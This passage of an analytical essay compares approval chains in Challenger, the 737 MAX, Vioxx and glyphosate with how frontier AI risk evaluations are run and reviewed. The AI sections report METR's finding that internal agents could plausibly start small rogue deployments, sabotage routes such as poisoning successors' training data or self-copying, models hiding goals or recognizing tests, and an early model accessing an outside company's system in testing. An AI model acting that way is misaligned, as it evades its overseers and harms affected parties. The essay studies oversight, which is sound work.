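Vaughan accepts that schedule pressure mattered but finds no evidence that managers knowingly broke rules or did wrong. Marshall's managers questioned every launch recommendation aggressively, though they were unusually harsh that night. They had also found real errors in Thiokol's charts, which the engineers had prepared separately in a hurry and sent without checking them together. During the private discussion, nobody in Alabama or Florida knew that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did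 not know that people there expected the launch to be called off. In her account, all but one of the engineers ended the evening expecting more damage to the seals but not a catastrophe.

The accounts conflict most directly over whether Reinartz and Mulloy should have told Aldrich. Vaughan argues that the managers followed NASA's rules. Mulloy pointed out that no launch criterion covered the temperature of the seals, so he needed no waiver from above. Aldrich testified that the rules required managers to bring him critical problems. All three could be right, because the managers themselves decided whether that rule applied, and they had just decided that the problem was not critical. If they were wrong, the rule would not bring their mistake to Aldrich's attention.

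Witnesses also disagreed about whether NASA pressured Thiokol. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, told the Commission that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data because the recommendation was unacceptable. Mulloy denied this. Reinartz told the Commission that the discussion had been thorough and professional.

Vaughan's explanation, the gradual normalization of deviance, gained influence after NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 and the accident board described a similar history. The board's report is not independent support for her explanation, because she wrote the relevant chapter.

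On either reading, Thiokol could have stopped the launch by sticking to its first answer, since Hardy had said he would not overrule the company. The approval chain was strict on paper, but the officials who needed Thiokol's consent were also its customer, and they could keep disputing its objection until its managers withdrew it.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

At Boeing, some engineers worked for both the manufacturer and the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. These authorized representatives judge whether designs meet federal requirements and are supposed to act on the FAA's behalf.

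Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how the design passed review.

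Authorized representatives stayed on Boeing's payroll, and a Boeing vice president was the lead administrator of the delegation program. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. In a draft 2020 survey of FAA safety staff, 49% of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, 43% thought the FAA delegated too much to industry, and 34% cited fear of retribution as one reason colleagues kept quiet. These surveys recorded perceptions, so they cannot measure how often pressure changed a technical finding.

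MCAS passed review on two bad assumptions. Boeing allowed it to act on a reading from one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing also expected pilots to counter any malfunction, although most of them did not know the system existed. Federal guidance assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not share that result with the FAA and was not required to.

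In 2013, an authorized representative of the FAA agreed with a plan to describe the MCAS software as part of an existing system, which would avoid stricter certification and extra pilot training. In 2016, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, both of which later contributed to the crashes. The representative did not pass the concerns to the FAA, and Boeing did not make adequate changes in response.

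The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the agency's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old aircraft models. HSToday's summary of the audit adds that Boeing's arrangements did not make the representatives independent enough, and that FAA engineers struggled to balance certification work with oversight.

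The representatives' position inside Boeing therefore helps explain why a warning within the company never reached the FAA. It explains the mistaken assumption about pilots less well, because the four-second figure came from federal guidance. Putting the representatives on the FAA's payroll might not have been enough, because the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes other design disputes in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists.

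After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The agency had not suppressed the estimate, but its decision-makers still judged that they had time to wait for the fix.

### Two drug offices and Vioxx

In 1999, the FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker, Merck, had designed to be gentler on the stomach. In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients showed that those on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems as those on naproxen, an older painkiller. But they also had 20 heart attacks, compared with 4 in the naproxen group.

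The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck favored the second explanation. To account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about four-fifths of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. The researchers had designed the trial to answer a question about stomachs, and it answered that question well. The FDA added information about heart risks to the label in 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found that the drug roughly doubled the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events.

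At the FDA, the Office of New Drugs decided whether to approve a drug and controlled what the agency did about it afterward. The Office of Drug Safety studied side effects once a drug was on sale but could only advise. To get a warning onto a label, its scientists had to persuade the office that had approved the drug.

David Graham, a scientist in the safety office, made the conflict public in testimony to the Senate Finance Committee in November 2004. A study he led of 1.4 million members of a California health plan had linked high doses of Vioxx to more than three times the risk of serious heart disease seen with a rival drug. Graham testified that superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions before a conference that August. He said the head of the Office of New Drugs had suggested changing them because the FDA was not considering a warning about high doses. If his account is right,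 the approval office wanted the finding changed to fit a decision it had already made.

Graham also complained about the burden of proof. A company had to show that its drug worked before approval, but afterward, he said, the approval office treated the drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it wasn't. Lund described a similar reversal, but at the FDA it happened to every drug at approval.

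The FDA rejected this account, saying that the discussion of Graham's conclusions was ordinary scientific review and that he had revised them voluntarily. At the same hearing, Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the Office of New Drugs, defended the agency's handling of the drug, saying that the studies had given conflicting results and that the FDA had acted on the risk by changing the label. She later told senators that the agency lacked the power to dictate a label's wording and had to negotiate it with the company. That lack of legal power would have slowed a warning no matter which office wanted it.

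The Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, reviewed the system in *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006). It found tension between the offices, poor management of scientific disagreement, and a clear imbalance of authority. It recommended giving the safety staff joint responsibility for decisions about drugs after approval. But it also blamed the FDA's shortage of money and weak legal powers. In 2007 Congress gave the agency authority to order safety studies and label changes.

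The evidence on Vioxx was also hard to weigh. In February 2005, five months after the withdrawal, an FDA advisory committee voted 17 to 15 that the drug could return to the market. Experts who had seen all the data split almost evenly, so the earlier hesitation could have arisen without an organizational cause. But ten of the 32 members had ties to makers of this type of drug, and nine of them voted for Vioxx. Without those ten members, the vote would have been 14 to 8 against.

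Graham's record beyond Vioxx is mixed. At the 2004 hearing he named five other drugs whose safety he said needed attention. Two of them, Bextra and Meridia, later left the market, partly because of heart risks. The active ingredients of the other three are still in use, and millions of people take one of those drugs, Crestor, for cholesterol. Because he named the drugs before the outcomes were known, this short list is a fairer test of his judgment than the case that made him famous.

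### Glyphosate: different questions and different studies

Glyphosate is the best-known active ingredient of the weedkiller Roundup. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. Regulators in Europe and the United States then seemed to reach the opposite conclusion.

| | IARC, 2015 | European Food Safety Authority, 2015 | US Environmental Protection Agency, 2017 |
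|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can it cause cancer under some circumstances? | Is it a cancer hazard, and is its approved use safe? | Is it likely to cause cancer at doses relevant to people? |
| Substance | Glyphosate and the products containing it | Mainly glyphosate alone | Mainly glyphosate alone |
| Studies | Publicly available ones | Public ones and companies' unpublished ones | Public ones and companies' unpublished ones |
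| Conclusion | Probably carcinogenic | Unlikely to be a cancer hazard | Not likely to be carcinogenic |

IARC assesses hazard, which is whether a substance can cause cancer. Risk also depends on how much of it people encounter. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues combined several studies and found a 41% higher rate of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, among the people most exposed to glyphosate-based weedkillers. About 2 in 100 Americans develop this cancer in their lifetime. If the weedkillers cause the increase, the figure for the most exposed workers would be about 2.8 in 100, while the effect on someone eating treated grain could be too small to measure. IARC could then be right to call glyphosate a hazard, and a food regulator could be right that meals containing traces of it are safe.

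A joint panel of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency did ask about diet in 2016, and concluded that food was unlikely to pose a cancer risk. The two groups had answered different questions, but newspapers reported that the World Health Organization had contradicted itself.

The difference between hazard and risk cannot explain the whole dispute, because the European authority also judged hazard. European law requires regulators to classify the harm a pesticide can cause before they consider how much of it people will be exposed to. IARC and the European authority therefore disagreed about the hazard itself, at least for glyphosate on its own.

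Part of that disagreement came from which studies each side considered. IARC uses only evidence that outsiders can examine. Regulators also receive studies that manufacturers commission to meet legal requirements, many of them unpublished. In 2019, Charles Benbrook compared the tests for genetic damage behind the IARC and American reviews. About 70% of the published tests that IARC relied on were positive, compared with about 1% of the company-commissioned tests that the American review mainly relied on. Benbrook has been a paid expert for people suing the manufacturer, but anyone can check his count against the two reviews.

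Such a large gap might mean that companies produce reassuring results, or that journals prefer to publish alarming ones. Many of the published tests used complete weedkillers, whose other ingredients may also be harmful.

The assessors also interpreted some of the same studies differently. In one experiment on male mice, with about 50 animals in each group, the first examination found kidney tumors in none of the untreated mice, none at the low dose, one at the middle dose and three at the high dose. A statistical test for a trend across all four groups suggests a real effect, but comparing only the high-dose group with the untreated mice does not, because a difference of three to none could easily be chance. A later examination reported a tumor in one untreated mouse, which weakened the trend. IARC gave more weight to trends, while regulators gave more to direct comparisons, to the fact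 that the doses were extremely high, and to how often untreated mice develop such tumors.

The timing of publication also affected IARC's finding. A large study of American pesticide users, published in 2018, followed about 54,000 people and found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Aaron Blair, who chaired IARC's panel, knew of unpublished results from this study in 2015 and acknowledged in a court case that they would have made the "probable" classification less likely. IARC's rules barred the panel from using unpublished data because nobody else can check it, but in this case that meant excluding good evidence.

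Each side has accused the other of being influenced by outside interests. Critics of IARC point to Christopher Portier, a scientist who advised the panel and soon afterward began paid work for lawyers suing Monsanto, then the maker of Roundup. Portier had no vote, and he denied that the work had influenced his views. Reuters also reported that IARC had removed statements favorable to glyphosate while editing a draft. IARC answered that drafts are deliberative documents and that its experts had agreed on the final text.

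Critics of the regulators point to documents released in the same lawsuits. In one email, a Monsanto employee described an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency offering to help stop another agency's review. Other emails suggested that Monsanto staff had helped write an influential scientific review published in 2000 under outside authors' names. The journal retracted it in 2025. Researchers also found that Germany's risk institute, which prepared the first European assessment, had copied long passages from the manufacturers' application. The institute said it was normal practice to reuse an applicant's text after checking it.

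These charges give reasons to distrust particular documents, but they don't establish whether glyphosate causes cancer. In 2022 an appeals court set aside the US agency's cancer conclusion, partly because the agency had not followed its own guidelines, but the conclusion might still be true.

### Cases chosen because they ended badly

*Challenger*, the 737 MAX and Vioxx are famous because people died. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalized deviance in every industry it examined, including nuclear power, health care and rail. This suggests the pattern is common, but a common pattern can be a poor warning sign. If managers overrule engineers before a fifth of all launches, and overruling has no effect on safety, about a fifth of accidents will still follow an overruling.

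The FAA responded to the House investigation by saying that its certification processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. Those processes included delegation to manufacturers for decades, during which flying became much safer. That record does not excuse the handling of MCAS, but an account of delegation based only on the MAX is incomplete.

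On the morning of the *Challenger* launch, NASA received a second warning. Ice had covered parts of the launch tower overnight, and Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, told NASA it could not assure a safe flight. NASA's engineers calculated that falling ice would not hit the orbiter, and managers went ahead. The Commission thought NASA again appeared to be requiring a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe. It also determined that the ice did not cause the accident. Few people would have heard of either decision if the seals had held.

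## Who evaluates frontier AI models and who approves the findings

Investigators reconstructed the approval chains behind *Challenger* and the 737 MAX after people had died. AI developers publish parts of their approval chains in advance, and some outside evaluators now publish the terms on which they work. These documents show where pressure could affect a risk judgment, but not that anyone applied pressure or that a judgment was wrong.

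### Who decides inside the developers

The table covers three developers of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Anthropic's column follows the July 2026 version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. OpenAI's column draws on its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law. Google DeepMind's column follows the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Google has since revised it, so some details may have changed.

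| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | Its own experts, with outside parties where it sees fit | Its own staff; it may also use outside evaluators | Its own staff, sometimes with outside testers |
| Who writes the risk judgment | Internal subject experts | Staff, with recommendations from a Safety Advisory Group | Staff, who prepare a safety case |
| Who can change it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, after internal feedback | The Safety Advisory Group and senior leadership | Internal councils |
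| Who decides on release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior leadership | The "appropriate" internal governance body |
| Can a board intervene? | Usually told after approval; must approve in one situation | A board committee oversees decisions, and the board can reverse them | The framework describes no role for the parent company's board |

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a risk report before it goes to the two bodies above the chief executive, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the company's marginal risk being low, which means the company has conceded that the industry's models are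 dangerous. If the company wrongly rates a risk "very low", the board receives the report only after the decision has been made.

Anthropic must commission an outside review if the Trust asks for one, though that review may be private or cover only part of a report. Otherwise, it must commission a full review only if a model has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge it. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out an earlier threshold of this kind required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The forensic experts' loyalties showed most in subjective judgments like these.

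In July Anthropic revised the threshold. A model no longer crosses it if the overall pace of AI progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. The company reasons that the threshold should mark the start of a runaway acceleration, and that a steady pace is evidence against one. But the same wording helps determine when a full outside review becomes mandatory, so the revision may also delay that review.

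Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend on its business to survive. They get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, have 30 days to comment, and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. The chief executive has already approved the report by the time they comment, so a harsh review can embarrass the company but can't prevent the approval.

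Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July 2026, and the changes strengthened some checks and loosened others. In April it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. The February version had required "separate internal reviewers" to criticize each draft, but the current one requires only comprehensive internal feedback, which close colleagues of the drafters could supply. The February version also promised the full report to all staff with regular clearance. Since July, at least 200 employees get the full text and the rest get a lightly redacted one, because Anthropic considers some of the material too sensitive for a growing workforce. That concern is reasonable, but the restriction leaves fewer people who might notice an omission like the unfiltered feedback platforms. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research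 center GovAI, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

OpenAI has an extra stage in which its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs, and senior leadership accepts or rejects the advice. The May 2026 framework calls the decision whether a model has reached a danger threshold a "holistic judgment". It also requires a written justification for accepting a risk, including the conditions under which it might no longer hold. This rule is useful because someone can later check whether those conditions arose.

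OpenAI says that, in applying the framework, it has at least sometimes treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. It did so publicly on August 7, 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a then unreleased model. The company had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. Later that month, it paused its largest planned training run of one type and began preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

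### What happened to OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI reorganized its safety work in the same weeks. An early draft of its framework had assigned a Preparedness team to test models, monitor and forecast risks, and report regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. In July 2026, OpenAI merged safety and research under one vice president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its duties among senior staff in existing teams.

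OpenAI denied this on August 18, saying the team still existed, with separate leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. Engadget apologized for repeating the original story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and said the only change was Dylan Scandinaro's departure as head of preparedness. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on AI systems that improve themselves. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web points out in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that both sides describe much the same arrangement, with senior people each taking one subject.

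OpenAI removed the person who headed the team, but nobody has established that it dissolved the team itself. The May framework lists the head of preparedness among those who may propose changes to it, and OpenAI named no successor in its statement. The head of safety may now combine the findings on the three subjects. Someone needs to, because a model with moderate hacking skill and a moderate ability to improve itself could be more dangerous than either subject lead would conclude alone.

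The Next Web also gives the case for the change, which is that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them, and moving the analysis next to the engineering may get more of them acted on. Wilensky favored a similar arrangement, with accountants inside the factories, but those accountants depended on a central department for promotion. OpenAI has not said who controls its subject leads' pay and careers, so it is unclear whether they have similar protection. The company also has not said who decided to slow Astra. That decision came after the reorganization, so the new structure evidently did not prevent a costly precaution.

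### METR's terms in the 2026 pilot

Outside evaluators usually need the developer's permission to see important information. From February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on whether AI agents working inside those companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of the pilot's terms.

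Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the private facts that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. Some earlier agreements required METR to submit whole evaluation reports for approval.

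The companies could also remove or anonymize private information. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing fact highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says it did not note the removal of some interesting supporting details. Each company could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its private information.

If a company can withdraw from an industry report without readers being told, the report can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose six companies join, two of them have serious problems, and one of those two leaves. Readers then see one company in five with serious problems instead of two in six, and cannot tell that one is missing. METR's report gives no reason to think this happened, but under the terms, readers would not have known if it had.

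METR also restrained itself. It says its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as how hard to argue over redactions. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and in some cases it dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Dropping such claims is ordinary good editing, but it creates a bias if METR didn't hold flattering claims to the same standard.

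The main finding was still unwelcome. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them hard to shut down. An evaluator whom the companies could silence would probably not have published that. But the finding applied to four companies, so it was easier for each to accept than a finding about its own models alone.

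### Producing facts and reviewing evidence

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes producing new facts, for example by testing a model or trying to break into a company's computers, from analyzing evidence that mostly comes from the company. People often lump the two together as outside assessment. He doubts that one organization needs to do both, because they require different skills, and he expects outsiders to produce only a small share of the facts relevant to a risk judgment. An assessor of overall risk will then work several steps away from whoever made the original observation, and uncertainty absorption causes errors across those steps.

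Shlegeris also asks whether a report's conclusion rests on facts that the report leaves out. If an assessor writes that "based on private facts, things look ok," readers must trust the assessor because they cannot see the evidence. This can be the only way to use commercial secrets. Shlegeris judges that METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage report relied partly on private facts, while an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case relied on evidence that readers could see.

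SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, mainly produces facts, and it can insist on stricter terms. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and write-up. Developers see its reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to hide poor performance or unfavorable findings. If SecureBio removes something, it says whether the removal materially affects its conclusions. Where disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that the developer cannot quote its findings out of context.

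SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of testing and takes no money from others. It discloses which companies pay and refuses any payment that depends on the result. It also asks for versions of the model without safety filters, and states in its report if its access was insufficient. To stop developers from training a model to pass, it keeps some test questions entirely private and compares results on those with results on the rest.

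These promises cover SecureBio's conduct and can't oblige a developer to invite it back. METR's terms look weaker partly because it asked for more. Letting a biology tester publish a score poses little risk to a company, much less than showing an outsider how it monitors its own systems.

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) collect reports that developers have restricted what evaluators could learn about a model and demanded very fast results. They write that companies largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what becomes public. Companies have this control even when no money is involved, because an evaluator who works by invitation still accepts the company's conditions.

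The government institutes in Britain (UK AISI) and the United States (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) are publicly funded, so no developer can threaten their income. But both began by testing unreleased models under voluntary agreements, which leaves developers with some of the same control over access. CAISI did not need an invitation to evaluate models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, because anyone can download them. However, the American government had its own interest in how Chinese models compared. Governments can also change an institute's task. In 2025 both governments renamed their institutes and dropped the word "safety" from their names.

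### Evaluators inside the building

In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges in their companies. Anthropic then arranged with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation business. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first four assessors. They are to examine how OpenAI aligns, safeguards and monitors its models.

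An evaluator who works in a company's offices with a staff login can notice things that no questionnaire would ask about. An evaluator embedded at Anthropic in 2025 might have learned from the staff who ran the feedback platforms that the weapons filters were off. But people who work beside a company's engineers every day may come to share their assumptions, a risk that Boeing's authorized representatives illustrate. Unlike those representatives, the embedded assessors belong to other organizations. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes, and conversations with employees.

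Kalkar and colleagues warn that tensions over publishing findings threaten the embedded evaluators' independence, and that limits on time and information could weaken the findings. OpenAI's protocols provide for "responsible disclosure periods", a term from computer security for a delay that lets a company fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. A fixed delay does the public little harm, but a company that can keep extending the delay can in practice veto publication. The most important term in an evaluation contract is therefore one that lets the evaluator publish on a set date without the company's consent.

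Embedding may also make the assessors less independent of one another. If the same few organizations test models, review risk reports and embed staff in the companies, one organization's mistake can appear in several supposedly separate assessments.

### Laws and the White House accord

American states have begun to define who counts as an independent evaluator. Several use the term "independent verification organization" for an expert body that checks an AI system against set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues describe four new laws:

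| State | Passed in 2026 | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | April | Has a state commission study whether verifiers would be feasible and useful |
| Connecticut | May | Starts a pilot in which the state may select up to five verifiers to test AI systems against its standards |
| Illinois | July | Requires large frontier developers to have yearly independent audits for catastrophic risk from 2028 |
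| California | September | Lets a state agency designate verifiers that show expertise, independence and documented methods |

Only the Illinois law requires developers to undergo outside scrutiny. California's law sets a standard for verifiers but doesn't require anyone to hire one, though a companion bill requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. In Congress, a bipartisan bill introduced in July would require large developers to be assessed every six months by verifiers licensed through the Commerce Department.

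The White House has moved faster, by agreement with the companies. Reuters reported on December 3, 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, under a voluntary accord they signed in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check against. The companies will also be the auditors' clients, as factories in Gujarat were under the old system. An auditor can still do honest work on those terms, particularly if someone else later checks a sample of it.

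European rules rely more on the developer's own board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assign responsibility for checking that their risk management works, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code does not require an outsider to do this checking, but it does ask for independent outside testing of models, with exceptions such as when a developer searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. OpenAI's European framework says only that the company "may" seek such help. Since August 2026, the AI Act has also allowed the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, a power that no invited evaluator has.

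### Four designs and the objections to them

**Internal audit reporting to the board.** Banks and listed companies commonly have an audit department that works inside the firm but answers to its directors. Gomez and colleagues propose the same for AI developers. These auditors could examine a model's behavior, the systems around it (access controls, logging, monitoring), or the way the company makes decisions. Audits of model behavior are the most direct but go out of date fastest, because new ways of defeating safeguards keep appearing. Audits of the surrounding systems stay current longer and require less specialized AI knowledge. Such an audit might have found the missing filters at Anthropic, since auditors routinely check that a control runs everywhere it should.

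An internal auditor can see secrets that a company would never show an outsider. But the auditor is still an employee, and in a founder-dominated company the board may want the same things as the chief executive. Gomez and colleagues also cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would come after most releases. They suggest combining a permanent internal head of audit with outside specialists, which should improve expertise more than independence.

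Developers could pay into a common fund, and someone else would choose and pay the evaluators. This would remove the fear of losing a client, as central payment did in Gujarat, but evaluators would then have a reason to please whoever distributes the money. Developers would also still control access, so an evaluator with a guaranteed income could still lose it. METR attributed its own restraint to the need for good relationships.

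**Licensed verifiers.** Licensing can require financial independence, proven methods and a public record, and the state can revoke a license. There is little agreement on what the tests should be, as many of the bills state. Licensing under those conditions could entrench immature methods or let the industry write the standards. Strict independence rules might also exclude the people who build frontier models, who know the most about them. Kalkar and colleagues add that a finding should apply only to a specific version of a system in a specific use. Customers may well read a license holder's approval as a verdict on the whole company.

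A government that tests AI models can compel access, pay evaluators from taxes and use classified knowledge. Classified knowledge matters most for nuclear weapons, which OpenAI's May framework says nobody can fully study outside a classified setting. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for stronger public institutions to test models before release. One objection is that governments also want particular answers, as the removal of the analysts who wrote the Venezuela assessment showed. Public salaries also make it hard to keep specialists whom AI companies want to hire, and secrecy could leave the public with findings but no evidence for them.

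All but the first of these designs may yield less information if developers can still refuse to cooperate. Evaluators can respond by marking a developer down for whatever it withholds, which puts the burden of proof on the developer and removes the reward for hiding bad results. AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on safety, rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little. According to Buck Shlegeris, some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. A low score for secrecy is a poor estimate of the danger, and employees who know the private facts can see that it is wrong. If the evaluator instead gives its best guess, a company with bad results scores better by withholding them.

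## One outside evaluator's reviews of one company's risk reports

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk judgments. The reviewer and the company stayed the same while the question changed, so the series is a test of how much depends on the question. The test is rough because METR's access also changed.

| Review published | Question | Anthropic's rating | What METR worked from |
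|---|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, one formal staff interview |
| March 12, 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, other company material, METR's own tests |
| May 8, 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Very low | The report, other company material, METR's own tests |
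| October 20, 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low | The internal version of the report only |
| November 5, 2026 | Automated research by models in use on July 15 | Low | Private report, internal performance data, about 15 staff interviews |

### Sabotage by Opus 4 and Opus 4.6

Anthropic wrote the first of these reports as practice for obligations it might take on later. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covered nine ways a model's actions could lead to a later catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself outside the company. The report's case rested on three claims about Opus 4: the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

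In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted the rating and Anthropic's view of all nine routes. It thought the evidence was strong enough in total, but only "mostly" agreed about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. Its main objection was that a model might act on a bad intention without writing it out. Training could teach the model to pursue a hidden goal, or to recognize a test, by something like instinct, and then both its written reasoning and its test results would look innocent. METR considered this unlikely in Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

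Anthropic revised its report in response to many of METR's criticisms. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor problems, and the published version listed three significant and nine minor problems, some of them new. METR also asked Anthropic to summarize some facts it had redacted about how Opus 4 differed from earlier models, and Anthropic added a short summary.

By March 2026, the model was more capable and METR had more doubts about the argument. METR still agreed with the rating for Opus 4.6 but disagreed mainly over the alignment assessment, the set of tests meant to reveal whether a model acts against its makers' wishes. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. Anthropic sent a revised report on March 3, and METR reviewed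 both versions but advised readers to rely on its review of the original. This is useful because readers can judge the company's work as it was before the reviewer helped improve it.

METR's confidence in March came partly from weeks of public use without a major incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained access to an outside company's system during a test in January. Nobody noticed until August, when staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR. METR's statement was still accurate, because this happened in testing and not in public use. But the incident shows that an apparently clean record is weak evidence when nobody has searched the logs.

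### A staff survey in place of a test

The May review covered a different danger, that AI systems able to do research and development by themselves might advance a dangerous technology, including AI itself, faster than anyone could manage. Anthropic rated the risk of this kind of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or any weaker model as very low.

Anthropic had few ways to test this. Its system card for Opus 4.6, the technical document published with the model, said the model had already passed most of the automated tests, so those tests could no longer rule out dangerous ability. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. None of the 16 participants believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. The February risk report, which probably drew on the same survey, also cited staff answers as evidence.

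METR thought these answers provided little evidence about the overall risk, and gave several reasons.

The sample was only 16 people. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, a result of none out of 16 would be consistent with up to 17% of all staff holding the opposite view. A bigger survey would measure staff opinion more precisely, but it wouldn't reveal whether everyone at the company had misjudged the model in the same way.

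METR also thought the answer options were too coarse. When people can only answer yes or no, someone who sees a 30% chance of automation gives the same answer as someone who sees none. Decision-makers need to know that difference when the risk is catastrophic.

The question's framing was also a problem, because someone whose work now goes three times as fast can still honestly say that AI could not replace a researcher. METR similarly criticized the company's whole argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it fully automated anything.

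METR also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one person's missing answer as a "no". If the missing answer was to the question about replacing a researcher, the result was really none out of 15, and the 17% limit becomes 18%. That hardly changes the statistics. The mistake matters more because the people who drafted, checked and approved the report all missed it, and an outside reader caught it. It made the result look more reassuring, but a single mistake can't show that the company was biased toward reassuring results.

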